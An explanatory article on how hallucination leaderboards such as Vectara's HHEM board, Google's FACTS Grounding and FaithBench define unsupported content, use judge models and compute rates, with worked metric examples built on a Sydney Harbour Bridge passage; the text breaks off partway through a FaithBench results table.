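# Hallucination leaderboards and judge models: how the rates are produced and what they can be compared with

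## What a hallucination leaderboard measures

A hallucination leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by how often they make claims that a source document or real-world facts do not support. Definitions of "hallucination" vary. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as fluent, grammatical text that is either factually wrong or unsupported by outside evidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the term more narrowly, for plausible falsehoods. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three tries.

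These definitions do not always classify the same statements as hallucinations, since a sentence can be true without being supported by a given document. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a standard definition to the variety of tasks and errors that the term "hallucination" covers.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source document, whether or not that document is true, while factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, whether or not any document states them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separated the two for machine-written summaries, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts hallucinations this way. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues,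 2024) makes the same division but calls both halves "factuality".

Here is a short passage, with its facts taken from the National Museum of Australia's *Sydney Harbour Bridge* and from the National Film and Sound Archive:

> The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened on 19 March 1932 and joined the northern and southern shores of the harbour. A large crowd came to the ceremony. Before the Premier, Jack Lang, could cut the ribbon, Francis de Groot rode up on a horse and slashed it with a sword. Police led de Groot away, and Lang cut the retied ribbon.

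Suppose a model summarizes it in four sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Against the passage | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge joined the two shores of the harbour. | Supported | True |
| It opened in 1934. | Contradicted | False |
| The bridge is in Australia. | Not stated | True |
| The interruption took the crowd by surprise. | Plausible, not stated | Probably true, hard to check |

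The Australia sentence is true, but the passage does not contain it. Maynez and colleagues call such an addition a "factual hallucination". Conversely, if the passage misprinted the year as 1923, a summary that repeated 1923 would be faithful but false. Most readers would assume that the crowd was surprised, but nothing in the passage strictly implies it. Unsupported content is anything the source neither states nor implies, and people disagree about how much inference "implies" allows.

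The standard used to judge summaries can change a hallucination rate by several percentage points. Annotators found 26.9% of summaries faithful for the best of the four summarizers that Maynez and colleagues tested. Including summaries that were unfaithful but true raised the share to 34.7%. Whether true additions should count as hallucinations is disputed. The system's hallucination rate is 73.1% if they count and 65.3% if they don't.

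### Why a model does the scoring

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs and a rule for scoring the responses. A leaderboard is a table of many models' scores on a benchmark. The amount of text to score grows quickly. The software company Vectara has tested more than 130 models for its leaderboard. Google's FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, so ten models produce 17,190 long answers, each of which must be checked against a document.

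People can do this checking, but it is slow. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, hired three professional annotators to check 1,952 claims from model answers against web pages. The work took 294 hours and cost about $14,600, or $7.50 per claim. The model answers contained 11.3 claims on average, so checking one answer cost roughly $85.

How quickly a person can label claims depends heavily on the task. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) found that a person could label about 350 claims an hour, against about 20 for each of Niwa's annotators. But the claims in *MUCH* were fragments of very short answers, and the person labeling them already had a Wikipedia page that contained the correct answer, while Niwa's annotators had up to ten candidate pages to look through. Even at 350 claims an hour, the full *MUCH* set would have taken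 about 100 hours, so Dentan and colleagues used two OpenAI models to label it, for roughly $50.

A judge model labels another model's output as supported or unsupported. Almost all large hallucination leaderboards depend on one.

### The procedure in five steps

Benchmarks differ in many details but follow the same general procedure, and at each step the tester makes a choice that can change the final number.

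1. Choose the inputs. A faithfulness benchmark needs documents. A factuality benchmark usually needs closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, without documents or search (Kalai's birthday is one). The tester decides how long, how specialized and how difficult they are. Dentan and colleagues deliberately took questions that small models were likely to get wrong, because they wanted errors to study. Niwa and colleagues took theirs from misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A rate from either set describes those questions, and one should not expect it to hold for ordinary use.

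2. Prompt the model. An instruction to "summarize this passage" leaves room for the Australia sentence, while "use only what is in the passage" rules it out. The tester also decides how many outputs to collect, since the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Dentan and colleagues collected eight answers per question, from four models at two settings of randomness.

3. Split the output or keep it whole. The judge can read the bridge summary as one piece or as four claims, a claim being a statement that one can check on its own. Splitting takes more than cutting at full stops. "It opened in 1934" becomes checkable only after something replaces "it" with the name of the bridge. Niwa and colleagues had a small language model do this, along with restoring dates and other context that a sentence loses when it stands alone. Dentan and colleagues wrote a simple program that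 cuts at punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". It is very fast and always gives the same result, but its claims are much smaller, so a count of claims from one method means little beside a count from the other.

4. Have a judge label each piece. The judge may be a trained detector, usually a small model built for this one job, or a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The prompt that Atasoy and colleagues used defines hallucination as information that the article does not support, and asks for a reason and the shortest offending stretch of text, or "none". Any answer other than "none" counts as a hallucination. Under that wording a judge ought to flag the Australia sentence. The tester also chooses which labels to allow. Dentan and colleagues began with a neutral label for ambiguous claims, found that it caused most of the disagreement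 between annotators, and dropped it. A judge without such a label has to put the crowd's surprise on one side or the other.

5. Turn the labels into a rate. The hallucination rate is the share of outputs, claims or questions that the benchmark counts as hallucinated, and it means nothing until one knows which of these is the denominator. If the judge flags only the wrong year, the bridge summary has a rate of 25% by claims. If it flags everything that the passage does not state, the rate is 75%. By whole summaries it is 100% either way. Or take ten summaries of four claims each, where three summaries contain a single error: 7.5% of claims are hallucinated, and 30% of summaries. At this step the tester also settles what to do with abstentions, where the model refuses or answers that it does not know.

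### Checking the judge against people

A judge makes mistakes, so testers compare its labels with human labels on a sample. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, published the counts for FaithJudge, a prompted judge that sees human-annotated summaries of the same article before it decides. Leaving aside 151 summaries that people had put in borderline categories, the counts were these:

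| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| People: supported | 27 | 176 | 203 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly hallucinated outputs that the judge flags, here 322 of 396, or 81%. The false alarm rate is the share of truly supported outputs that it wrongly flags, here 27 of 203, or 13%. ("Truly" means according to the human labels, which have problems of their own.)

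One might expect plain accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, to do as a summary of the two. It fails when hallucinations are rare. Consider a useless judge that never flags anything:

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 0 | 10 |
| People: supported | 0 | 90 |

Its accuracy is 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging sensitivity with one minus the false alarm rate. The useless judge gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, which is chance level, and FaithJudge gets (81% + 87%) / 2 = 84%. Real judges do come close to the useless one. With one of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tried, GPT-4o had an accuracy of about 85% while missing about 94% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded. (Their table gives that 94% as a false positive rate, because they treat "accurate" as the positive label.)

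F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the judge's flags that are correct. FaithJudge raised 349 flags and 322 were correct, so its precision is 92%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, which equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the wrong flags and the misses. For FaithJudge, that is 644 / (644 + 27 + 74) = 86%. The same calculation for the supported class gives 78%, and the average of the two F1 scores, 82%, is called F1-macro.

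Unlike balanced accuracy, F1 depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample. Give a judge with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate 1,000 outputs of which only 100 are hallucinated:

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 81 | 19 |
| People: supported | 117 | 783 |

Balanced accuracy is still 84%. Precision falls to 41%, because most of the flagged outputs are now supported, and F1 for the hallucinated class falls from 86% to 54%.

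Cohen's kappa starts from the fact that two labellers will agree fairly often by luck. If FaithJudge had kept its totals (349 flagged, 250 passed) but scattered its labels at random, the expected counts would have been:

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| People: hallucinated | 231 | 165 |
| People: supported | 118 | 85 |

Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on about 53% of summaries. The actual agreement was 83%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (83 − 53) / (100 − 53), or 0.64 before rounding the inputs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa also shifts with the mix of labels, and is only 0.47 for the 1,000 outputs above. F1 or kappa values from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable, even when the judge is the same.

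### From word overlap to prompted judges

Researchers first scored machine summaries by counting words. ROUGE, a set of measures from 2004, counts the words or short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, normally one written by a person. Suppose the reference is "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932". A summary that changes 1932 to 1934 shares six of the seven words and scores 86% on single words. "Jack Lang inaugurated the crossing in 1932", which the source passage supports, shares only three and scores 43%. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) identifies a general weakness here, which is that when most of the words match, a small change that makes the summary false barely lowers the score. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues checked 200 machine summaries by hand for *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) and found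 errors of this kind in 60.

Researchers next tried entailment models, which predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is much closer to what faithfulness means, and it needs no reference summary. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.43 with human faithfulness labels, against 0.20 for ROUGE on single words. A third method, which generates questions from the summary and tries to answer them from the document, reached only 0.04. One handicap for the entailment model was that it was trained on pairs of single sentences but tested on whole articles.

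SummaC, a method from 2022, dealt with the mismatch by comparing sentences. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo et al., 2026), it scores every summary sentence against every document sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. The drawback of averaging is that a wrong year in one sentence of a four-sentence summary can lower the score by at most a quarter.

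Then general-purpose models became good enough to follow instructions. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) describes an early prompted judge. The researchers gave ChatGPT a document and a summary and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the two were consistent. One version of the prompt added "let's think step by step". They tested it on six existing datasets, all older than ChatGPT.

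Tamber and colleagues point out that older collections of summaries come mostly from earlier systems, and that errors by current language models may be subtler and harder to spot. With a version of the 2023 prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini judged summaries by older systems with a balanced accuracy of 82.6%, but reached only 63.3% on FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten newer models. Part of that drop arises because FaithBench selected articles on which existing detectors disagreed.

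Some earlier methods are still used alongside prompted judges. Small trained detectors have stayed in use partly because prompted judges are expensive to run in bulk. Gharsallah and colleagues cite one detector, MiniCheck, that matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard test at about one four-hundredth of the cost. Entailment is also still used. *SAUCE* (November 2026) lists several known biases of prompted judges, including a preference for their own outputs and for longer summaries, and a tendency to miss small contradictions in fluent text. It proposes a method that extracts individual facts and tests each one for entailment.

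## How the Vectara and FACTS Grounding leaderboards produce a score

Vectara's leaderboard and Google's FACTS Grounding both measure faithfulness and follow the five steps above, but they differ in their tasks, scoring methods and published figures. On Vectara's leaderboard, each model summarizes passages, and a trained detector scores the summaries. In FACTS Grounding, each model answers requests that people wrote about particular documents, and several prompted judges score the answers. Vectara ranks models by hallucination rate, so lower is better, while Google reports the share of responses that pass, so higher is better.

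### Vectara's documents

The first dataset, from 2023, had about 1,000 passages with a median length of about 217 words. Most were news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail research collection, according to the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Others came from Wikipedia and from earlier datasets for summarization and fact-checking research.

Some models refused to summarize some of the passages because certain words set off content filters. Vectara reports that it computed the rates from the 831 passages that every model summarized, but some of the rates in its table can't have come from 831 summaries. Seven hallucinated summaries out of 831 round to 0.8% and eight round to 1.0%, yet one model has a rate of 0.9%. GPT-4o's rate of 1.5% is also impossible with 831 summaries. The figure of 831 may be left over from an earlier edition that covered fewer models.

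Whichever denominator Vectara used, the set was too small to separate the best models. If a model's true rate is 1.5%, the choice of passages alone can easily move its result by 0.8 points in either direction. In August 2025, 27 models had rates of 2.0% or lower, so their order meant very little. Vectara gave this crowding as a reason for replacing the dataset in late 2025.

The new dataset has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, an outside description of the project, gives the range as 50 to 24,000 words. The articles cover ten subjects: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. Vectara classes 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high. Its low-complexity example is a news feature by someone who has panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a passage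 from an electronic device's reference manual explaining which pins set the order in which the device tries its boot modes. With this many articles, the margin of sampling error for a model with a 3.3% hallucination rate is only about 0.4 percentage points either way.

Rates are generally higher on the new articles, so a figure from before the change says little beside one from after it.

Vectara tests models on summaries mainly because a summary comes with a source to check it against. For an arbitrary question, nobody outside the developer knows what the model was trained on, and building a judge that could verify any answer without a source would require solving the hallucination problem. Vectara also argues that summarizing resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and then has a model write an answer from them. This seems right for the writing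 step, though a summary test can't detect a search that found the wrong documents.

Vectara also calls the summary rate a good analogue of how truthful a model is overall, which is much harder to accept. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) point out in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that a model can be excellent at summarizing a document and still struggle with factual questions from memory, or vice versa.

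### One passage through Vectara's leaderboard

Suppose that the Sydney Harbour Bridge passage were one of the articles. At 60 words it would be among the shortest. Vectara puts it below a fixed prompt that asks for a concise and factual summary and gives four rules:

1. Use only the information in the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on internal knowledge.
2. Output the summary alone, with no introduction or explanation.
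3. Never exceed 20% of the original length.
4. Keep the tone of the passage.

The prompt also supplies a sentence with which the model can decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

The four-sentence summary from the earlier example breaks several of these rules. The sentence about Australia draws on outside knowledge, and the sentence about the crowd's surprise is an inference. The summary also has 27 words, while the limit for this passage is 12. (The limit for the longest articles is 4,800 words.) The published scoring procedure doesn't check length, however, so exceeding the limit doesn't directly lower a model's score.

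The 20% limit is new. The original prompt told the model to stick to the passage and asked for a summary "covering the core pieces of information described", but set no maximum length. Under that prompt, GPT-4o's summaries averaged 78 words, more than a third of the length of the median passage, and QwQ-32B-Preview's averaged 202, nearly the length of the median passage. The new prompt allows 43 words for a 217-word passage and no longer asks the model to cover the core information.

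The judge, Vectara's trained detector HHEM, then compares the summary with the passage and gives it a score from 0 to 1. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes 0 as indicating hallucination and 1 as indicating consistency with the source. Vectara treats any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. How much inference HHEM accepts depends on its training, because the prompt's rules, including any ban on inference, are addressed only to the model that writes the summary.

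If the bridge summary scores 0.2, it counts as one hallucinated summary. It would count the same at 0.49, but at 0.51 it would pass. The score is not used after this step.

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that score below 0.5. If a model summarizes 7,500 of the 7,731 articles and 300 of those summaries score below 0.5, its rate is 300 / 7,500, or 4.0%. The leaderboard excludes the 231 articles the model declined from this rate and accounts for them in a separate column, the answer rate. When the new dataset came out, the leading model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 3.3%, or roughly 250 articles.

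Each row of the table describes a particular version of a model at particular settings, and both can change the rate. In the August 2025 edition, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% with high reasoning effort and 4.9% with minimal effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 1.1% in its March version and 2.6% in its June version. Vectara set the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, to 0 for all models, but it could not treat them all identically. It added a line to the end of the prompt for Apple's OpenELM to introduce the summary, and it ran the Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode off.

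### HHEM's versions and what outsiders can check

HHEM stands for Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, after Simon Mark Hughes, to whom the leaderboard's page carries a memorial. There have been at least four versions:

| Version | Date | Access | Use on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | November 2023 | Open | First rankings |
| HHEM-2.0 | April 2024 | Vectara's platform only | None known |
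| HHEM-2.1 | Later in 2024 | Commercial, with a separate open version | Rankings until late 2025 |
| HHEM-2.3 | In use by May 2026 | Commercial | Current rankings |

The first version of HHEM was free to download and had been downloaded more than 100,000 times when Vectara's *HHEM v2* announced that the improved model would be available only through the company's platform. Version 2.0 worked in English, French and German. With version 2.1, described in *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara again released an open variant, HHEM-2.1-Open, and started a new leaderboard. It kept the HHEM-1.0 rankings online in a separate table, which was sensible because changing the judge can change a model's rate even when the model itself has not changed.

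Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* confirms that the leaderboard uses the commercial version of the judge model, not the open one. Someone who scores summaries with HHEM-2.1-Open therefore gets a rate from a different judge, and DEV.co warns that the open variant may perform differently from HHEM-2.3.

The original leaderboard was fairly easy to inspect because Vectara published the passages along with the models' summaries, so anyone could read a summary and decide whether it contained a hallucination. Vectara's *Hallucination-evaluation-leaderboard*, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a file of them. The new articles are private, which keeps developers from training on them but also from checking a disputed result. A customer can pay to run the commercial HHEM on other documents, but can't reproduce a model's results on the leaderboard.

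Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and in August 2025 its language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth in a table that its own detector had scored. This interest is a reason to want outside checks, which the private dataset makes harder, but it does not show that the rates are wrong.

### The requests in FACTS Grounding

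Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding on 17 December 2024 on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, with an initial ranking of nine models. Each of its 1,719 examples contains a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. People hired through outside firms wrote the requests. In one example, the model receives an article about robots that clean skyscraper windows and must explain how the robots work and what they mean for current window cleaners. In another, it receives a text on medical marijuana law and must say what the First Circuit, a US appeals court, concluded.

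The instructions vary in wording, and some also specify a format for the answer. For a text comparing economic systems, for example, the model must answer in headed sections with exactly three bullet points each, even though the request is only "which famous economists are mentioned?"

Jacovi and colleagues report a maximum document length of 32,000 tokens but a mean of 2,500, so most of the test involves texts of a few pages. Just over half of the documents are medical or legal, and the rest concern technology, finance and retail. The model has to find facts in 31.6% of the requests and write some kind of summary in about 42%, usually of the parts of the document that bear on a question. Only 3.8% of the requests are for a plain summary, which is the sole task in Vectara's test.

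Jacovi and colleagues told the writers to avoid requests that needed creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. They then read every example and removed those that broke these rules, along with documents that PDF conversion had made unreadable. These exclusions make the answers easier to judge, because it is harder to say whether a document "supports" an answer that needs a calculation. They also mean that the scores reflect less demanding tasks than those lawyers or doctors do at work.

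The documents were public before the benchmark existed, so models may have been trained on them. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new, that the benchmark tests whether a model's answer keeps to the document rather than whether the model has learned the content, and that all leading models were trained on largely the same web data. The second point is the strongest. Familiarity could even lower a model's score, since a model trained on other articles about the same subject has more outside material that could end up in its answer.

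Google split the requests at random into a public set of 860 and a private set of 859. Developers can study or train on the public set, but the score is an average over both sets.

### Three judges, one verdict each

The bridge passage can serve as the document in this procedure, with "What happened at the opening?" as the request and the same four sentences as the response. In the first version of the leaderboard, three prompted judges (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the document, request and response. Google used several judges because models tend to favour their own outputs, and all three companies had models in the ranking.

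The judges did not all get the same prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven and kept, for each judge, the one whose verdicts best matched human labels. Gemini and GPT-4o got a long prompt that asks for one of four labels for each sentence. Applied to the bridge response, they might come out like this:

| Sentence | Likely label |
|---|---|
| The Sydney Harbour Bridge joined the two shores of the harbour. | Supported |
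| It opened in 1934. | Contradictory |
| The bridge is in Australia. | Unsupported, or supported if the judge treats it as trivial |
| The interruption took the crowd by surprise. | Unsupported |

The fourth label is for sentences that need no support, such as greetings and opinions. Under the prompt, the judge must be strict and may use world knowledge only where it is "truly trivial". A judge could reasonably decide either way on whether Sydney's location is trivial in this sense.

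Claude's prompt was shorter. Claude was asked to mark each sentence of the response as accurate or inaccurate, then give a final answer. A sentence that Claude could not verify counted as inaccurate, and there was no label for sentences that need no support. A friendly closing line like "Enjoy your visit!" is therefore slightly more likely to count against a response when Claude is the judge, although under the leaderboard's own definition it should not.

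Whatever the prompt, each judge ends with one verdict for the whole response. A single ungrounded claim is enough to fail it. The bridge response fails because of the year alone, and a ten-paragraph answer with one unsupported detail fails in the same way. (A separate check, also by the judges, fails responses that are too vague to answer the request.)

Each judge's score is the percentage of responses that it passed, and the published FACTS Grounding score is the average over judges. If the bridge response had contained only the sentence about Australia, and two of the three judges had passed it, it would have added two thirds of a pass to the score, whereas a majority vote would have counted it as a full pass.

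The leader at launch was Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. These were its pass rates:

| | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 860 public requests | 86.4% | 77.4% | 84.8% |
| 859 private requests | 89.3% | 77.2% | 86.3% |

The average of the six is 83.6%, the top score in the first ranking. It is based on 5,157 verdicts on 1,719 responses, and about 4,310 of those verdicts were passes. The average doesn't show how many responses were grounded, because the judges disagreed about some of them, and it would be the same whether they disagreed about many responses or few. The remaining 16.4% is not a pure hallucination rate, because the same model scored 85.6% before the check for vague answers, so about two points come from that check.

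Jacovi and colleagues also combined the six rankings (three judges on two halves) by the Condorcet method, which compares models in pairs, and got the same order as with the averages. This is some evidence that the order doesn't depend on how the rankings are combined, but neither method can correct an error that all three judges share.

### Version 2 of FACTS Grounding

In December 2025 Google made FACTS Grounding one of four parts of a larger set of benchmarks, which Cheng and colleagues introduced. The other three parts test questions about images, closed-book questions and questions that need a web search. The requests and documents in the Grounding part stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the original three judges, and both received a slightly modified prompt. Cheng and colleagues chose the new pair after comparing several candidates with human labels. A response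 still fails if it contains one ungrounded claim, and the score is now the average of the two judges' scores.

Anthropic no longer has a model among the judges, though it still has models in the ranking. Both of the new judges are also ranked. In the first results for version 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash came second (69.9%) and GPT-5 third (69.6%), behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.2%).

The best score fell from 83.6% to 74.2% in a year, even though the requests were identical and the models were much newer. Stricter judges seem a more likely explanation than models getting that much worse at the task. But no model appears in both published tables, so they don't show how much the new judges affected the scores. Scores from version 1 and version 2 should not be plotted on the same chart.

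The confidence intervals in the new table also vary in width. For most models, the 95% interval is a little over 2 points either way, about what one would expect from 1,719 requests. It is 3.3 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 3.0 for OpenAI's o4 mini, which would be consistent with testing those models on only one of the two halves.

Google's "FACTS Score" is the average of four parts, and only Grounding measures faithfulness to a given text document, so the faithfulness figure is in the Grounding column. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score, 68.8%, but ranked fourth on Grounding, with 69.0%. Its other scores were 46.1% on images, 76.4% on closed-book questions and 83.8% on search.

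Kaggle runs the tests and updates the ranking. In March 2026 the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead in the four-part average with 67.71%. Cheng and colleagues had published a higher figure, 68.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro three months earlier, so the live table either had a different figure for the older model or no longer listed that model. A FACTS figure therefore needs a date as well as a version number.

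### Other faithfulness leaderboards

Vectara runs a second leaderboard, which uses FaithJudge as its judge instead of HHEM. According to Tamber and colleagues, it tests summarizing, answering questions from documents, and turning structured data such as tables into prose. "Vectara's hallucination rate" can therefore mean a result from either leaderboard. The software company Galileo's Hallucination Index also uses models to detect hallucinations. The HHEM leaderboard was still active in 2026, and DEV.co dates its latest update to May.

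### The design choices side by side

| | Vectara, 2023 to 2025 | Vectara, from late 2025 | FACTS Grounding, version 1 | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | About 1,000 passages | 7,731 articles | 1,719 requests, each with a document | As in version 1 |
| Length of source | Median about 217 words | 50 to 24,000 words | Mean 2,500 tokens, maximum 32,000 | As in version 1 |
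| Task | Summary | Summary of at most 20% of the length | Finding facts, summarizing, explaining, comparing | As in version 1 |
| Instruction to the model | Stick to the passage | Stick to the passage and do not infer | Answer from the document alone | As in version 1 |
| Judge | HHEM-1.0, then HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Judge's output | One score from 0 to 1 per summary | One score from 0 to 1 per summary | One verdict per response from each judge | One verdict per response from each judge |
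| What counts as a failure | Score below 0.5 | Score below 0.5 | Any ungrounded claim, or an answer too vague for the request | As in version 1 |
| Published figure | Share of summaries that fail | Share of summaries that fail | Average of three judges' pass rates | Average of two judges' pass rates |
| Open to outsiders | Passages, summaries and prompt | Prompt | 860 requests and the judge prompts | 860 requests |

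## What counts as unsupported content

Before a judge model can flag unsupported content, someone has to decide what it should flag. Most sentences in a summary are easy to classify, and the disagreements come from a few recurring cases. Any of these sentences could turn up in a summary of the Sydney Harbour Bridge passage:

| Case | Example | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | It opened in 1934. | The passage gives 1932. |
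| True addition | The bridge is in Australia. | The passage never names the country. |
| False addition | The bridge is in New Zealand. | The passage never names the country, so it doesn't contradict this either. |
| Inference | The interruption took the crowd by surprise. | Likely, given a man on a horse with a sword, but not stated. |
| Overstatement | A record crowd came to the ceremony. | The passage has only "a large crowd". |
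| Text that needs no support | Here is a short summary. | The sentence makes no claim about the bridge. |

Almost every definition counts the contradiction and the false addition as unsupported, and very few count the last sentence. Benchmarks differ on whether they count the true addition, the inference and the overstatement.

*LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, is at the lenient end. Its rules exempt "reasonable inference", simplified motives and broad descriptions of events, so they would allow the crowd's surprise. They also accept any cause that a summary gives for an event, direct or indirect. This seems too generous, since a wrong cause can distort a plot as badly as a wrong name. Yet the same rules count it as a hallucination if a summary has two characters "arguing" where the novel has them "talking".

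It is hard to judge whether an inference is supported because people leave out what their listeners already know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for details that a summary infers from circumstantial evidence. Suppose two people discuss whose turn it is to collect the children from school. A summary that calls them a couple is probably right, but they might be divorced, and neither of them said they were together.

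Some benchmarks also count errors other than additions as hallucinations. *HAD* (2025) includes the omission of key details when it makes the facts wrong. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, classifies an answer that misinterprets the question as a "faithfulness hallucination". But it never counts a cautious answer as a hallucination, and annotators can label a partly inaccurate answer "no hallucination" and record the inaccurate words separately.

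*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) attributes many of these differences to choices that benchmarks often leave unstated: what serves as the source of truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For a summary of a news article, it treats the article as the only source of truth, so outside knowledge can't override it. Stating this choice settles whether the true addition counts as unsupported, but not whether the inference does, because people can agree on the source and still disagree about what it implies.

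### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

The most widely used division comes from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the source document, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer directly from it. One of their examples uses summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One model wrote of "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't confirm that he had ever held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another model correctly placed the election in 2016, but the year isn't in the article, so it is an extrinsic hallucination.

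*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) later redefined both terms, using "intrinsic" for whatever the passage contradicts and "extrinsic" only for additions that are also not factual. The correct "2016" is therefore extrinsic under the 2020 definition but not under the *FaithBench* one. "It opened in 1934" is intrinsic in *FaithBench* because the passage contradicts it, but arguably extrinsic under the 2020 definition, since the number 1934 doesn't come from the passage.

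Some errors fit neither scheme well. Bao and colleagues describe a passage that mentions two unrelated works called "Hourglass", a song by the electronic duo Disclosure and an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album. Everything in that claim comes from the passage, but the passage doesn't explicitly rule the claim out.

In the 2020 study, additions (extrinsic hallucinations) were much more common than distortions (intrinsic hallucinations). For the best of the four systems, 64.1% of summaries contained an addition and 16.9% a distortion (some contained both). Over 90% of the additions were wrong. This is a good reason to check additions, but the figure describes models that are now six years old, and newer ones encode far more knowledge about the world.

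### FaithBench and its labels

FaithBench contains 750 human-labeled summaries, one from each of ten models for each of 75 passages. Bao and colleagues, many of them at Vectara, took the passages and summaries from Vectara's original leaderboard. They chose models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, mostly the smallest current version in each family because people use small models more.

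They wanted difficult cases because annotators' time is wasted on errors that software finds easily. They ran five detectors, among them Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o as a prompted judge, and treated a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. They kept the 115 passages with at least seven challenging summaries out of ten. They then removed passages that contradicted themselves, passages full of captions or advertisements, and sports reports with European terms that the annotators didn't know.

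Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, did the labelling. At least two worked on each summary. They marked every stretch of text that they suspected, gave it a label and wrote down a reason. The instructions told them to judge only against the passage, even where the passage is wrong about the world. There were three labels for suspect text:

| Label | Meaning | Source text | Summary text |
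|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | The passage contradicts it, or it is an addition that is neither inferable nor factual | Penguins cannot fly. | No birds can fly. |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it | President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. |
| Questionable | People may differ on whether it is a hallucination at all | A train arrived 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The delay was almost 3 hours. |

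Overstatement has no separate label. The penguin sentence is Unwanted and the train sentence is Questionable, so the label depends on how far the summary goes beyond the source. A dropped qualification can also be labeled Unwanted, as when "the Earth was believed flat" becomes "the Earth was flat".

The Benign label is the most debatable, because it depends on what a reader would welcome. In one of the official examples, the source says "I ate a lot for lunch" and the summary says "Overeating causes obesity". The second sentence is broadly true, but the person who wrote the first would probably not welcome it in a summary.

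To get one label per summary, Bao and colleagues took the worst label that any annotator had given to any part of it. From best to worst, the order is consistent, Benign, Questionable, Unwanted. (The annotators agreed much less often about the two middle labels than about the outer two.) A model's hallucination rate then depends on where one draws the line. These are the rates for five of the ten models, with each model's rank among all ten in brackets:

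| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and Questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
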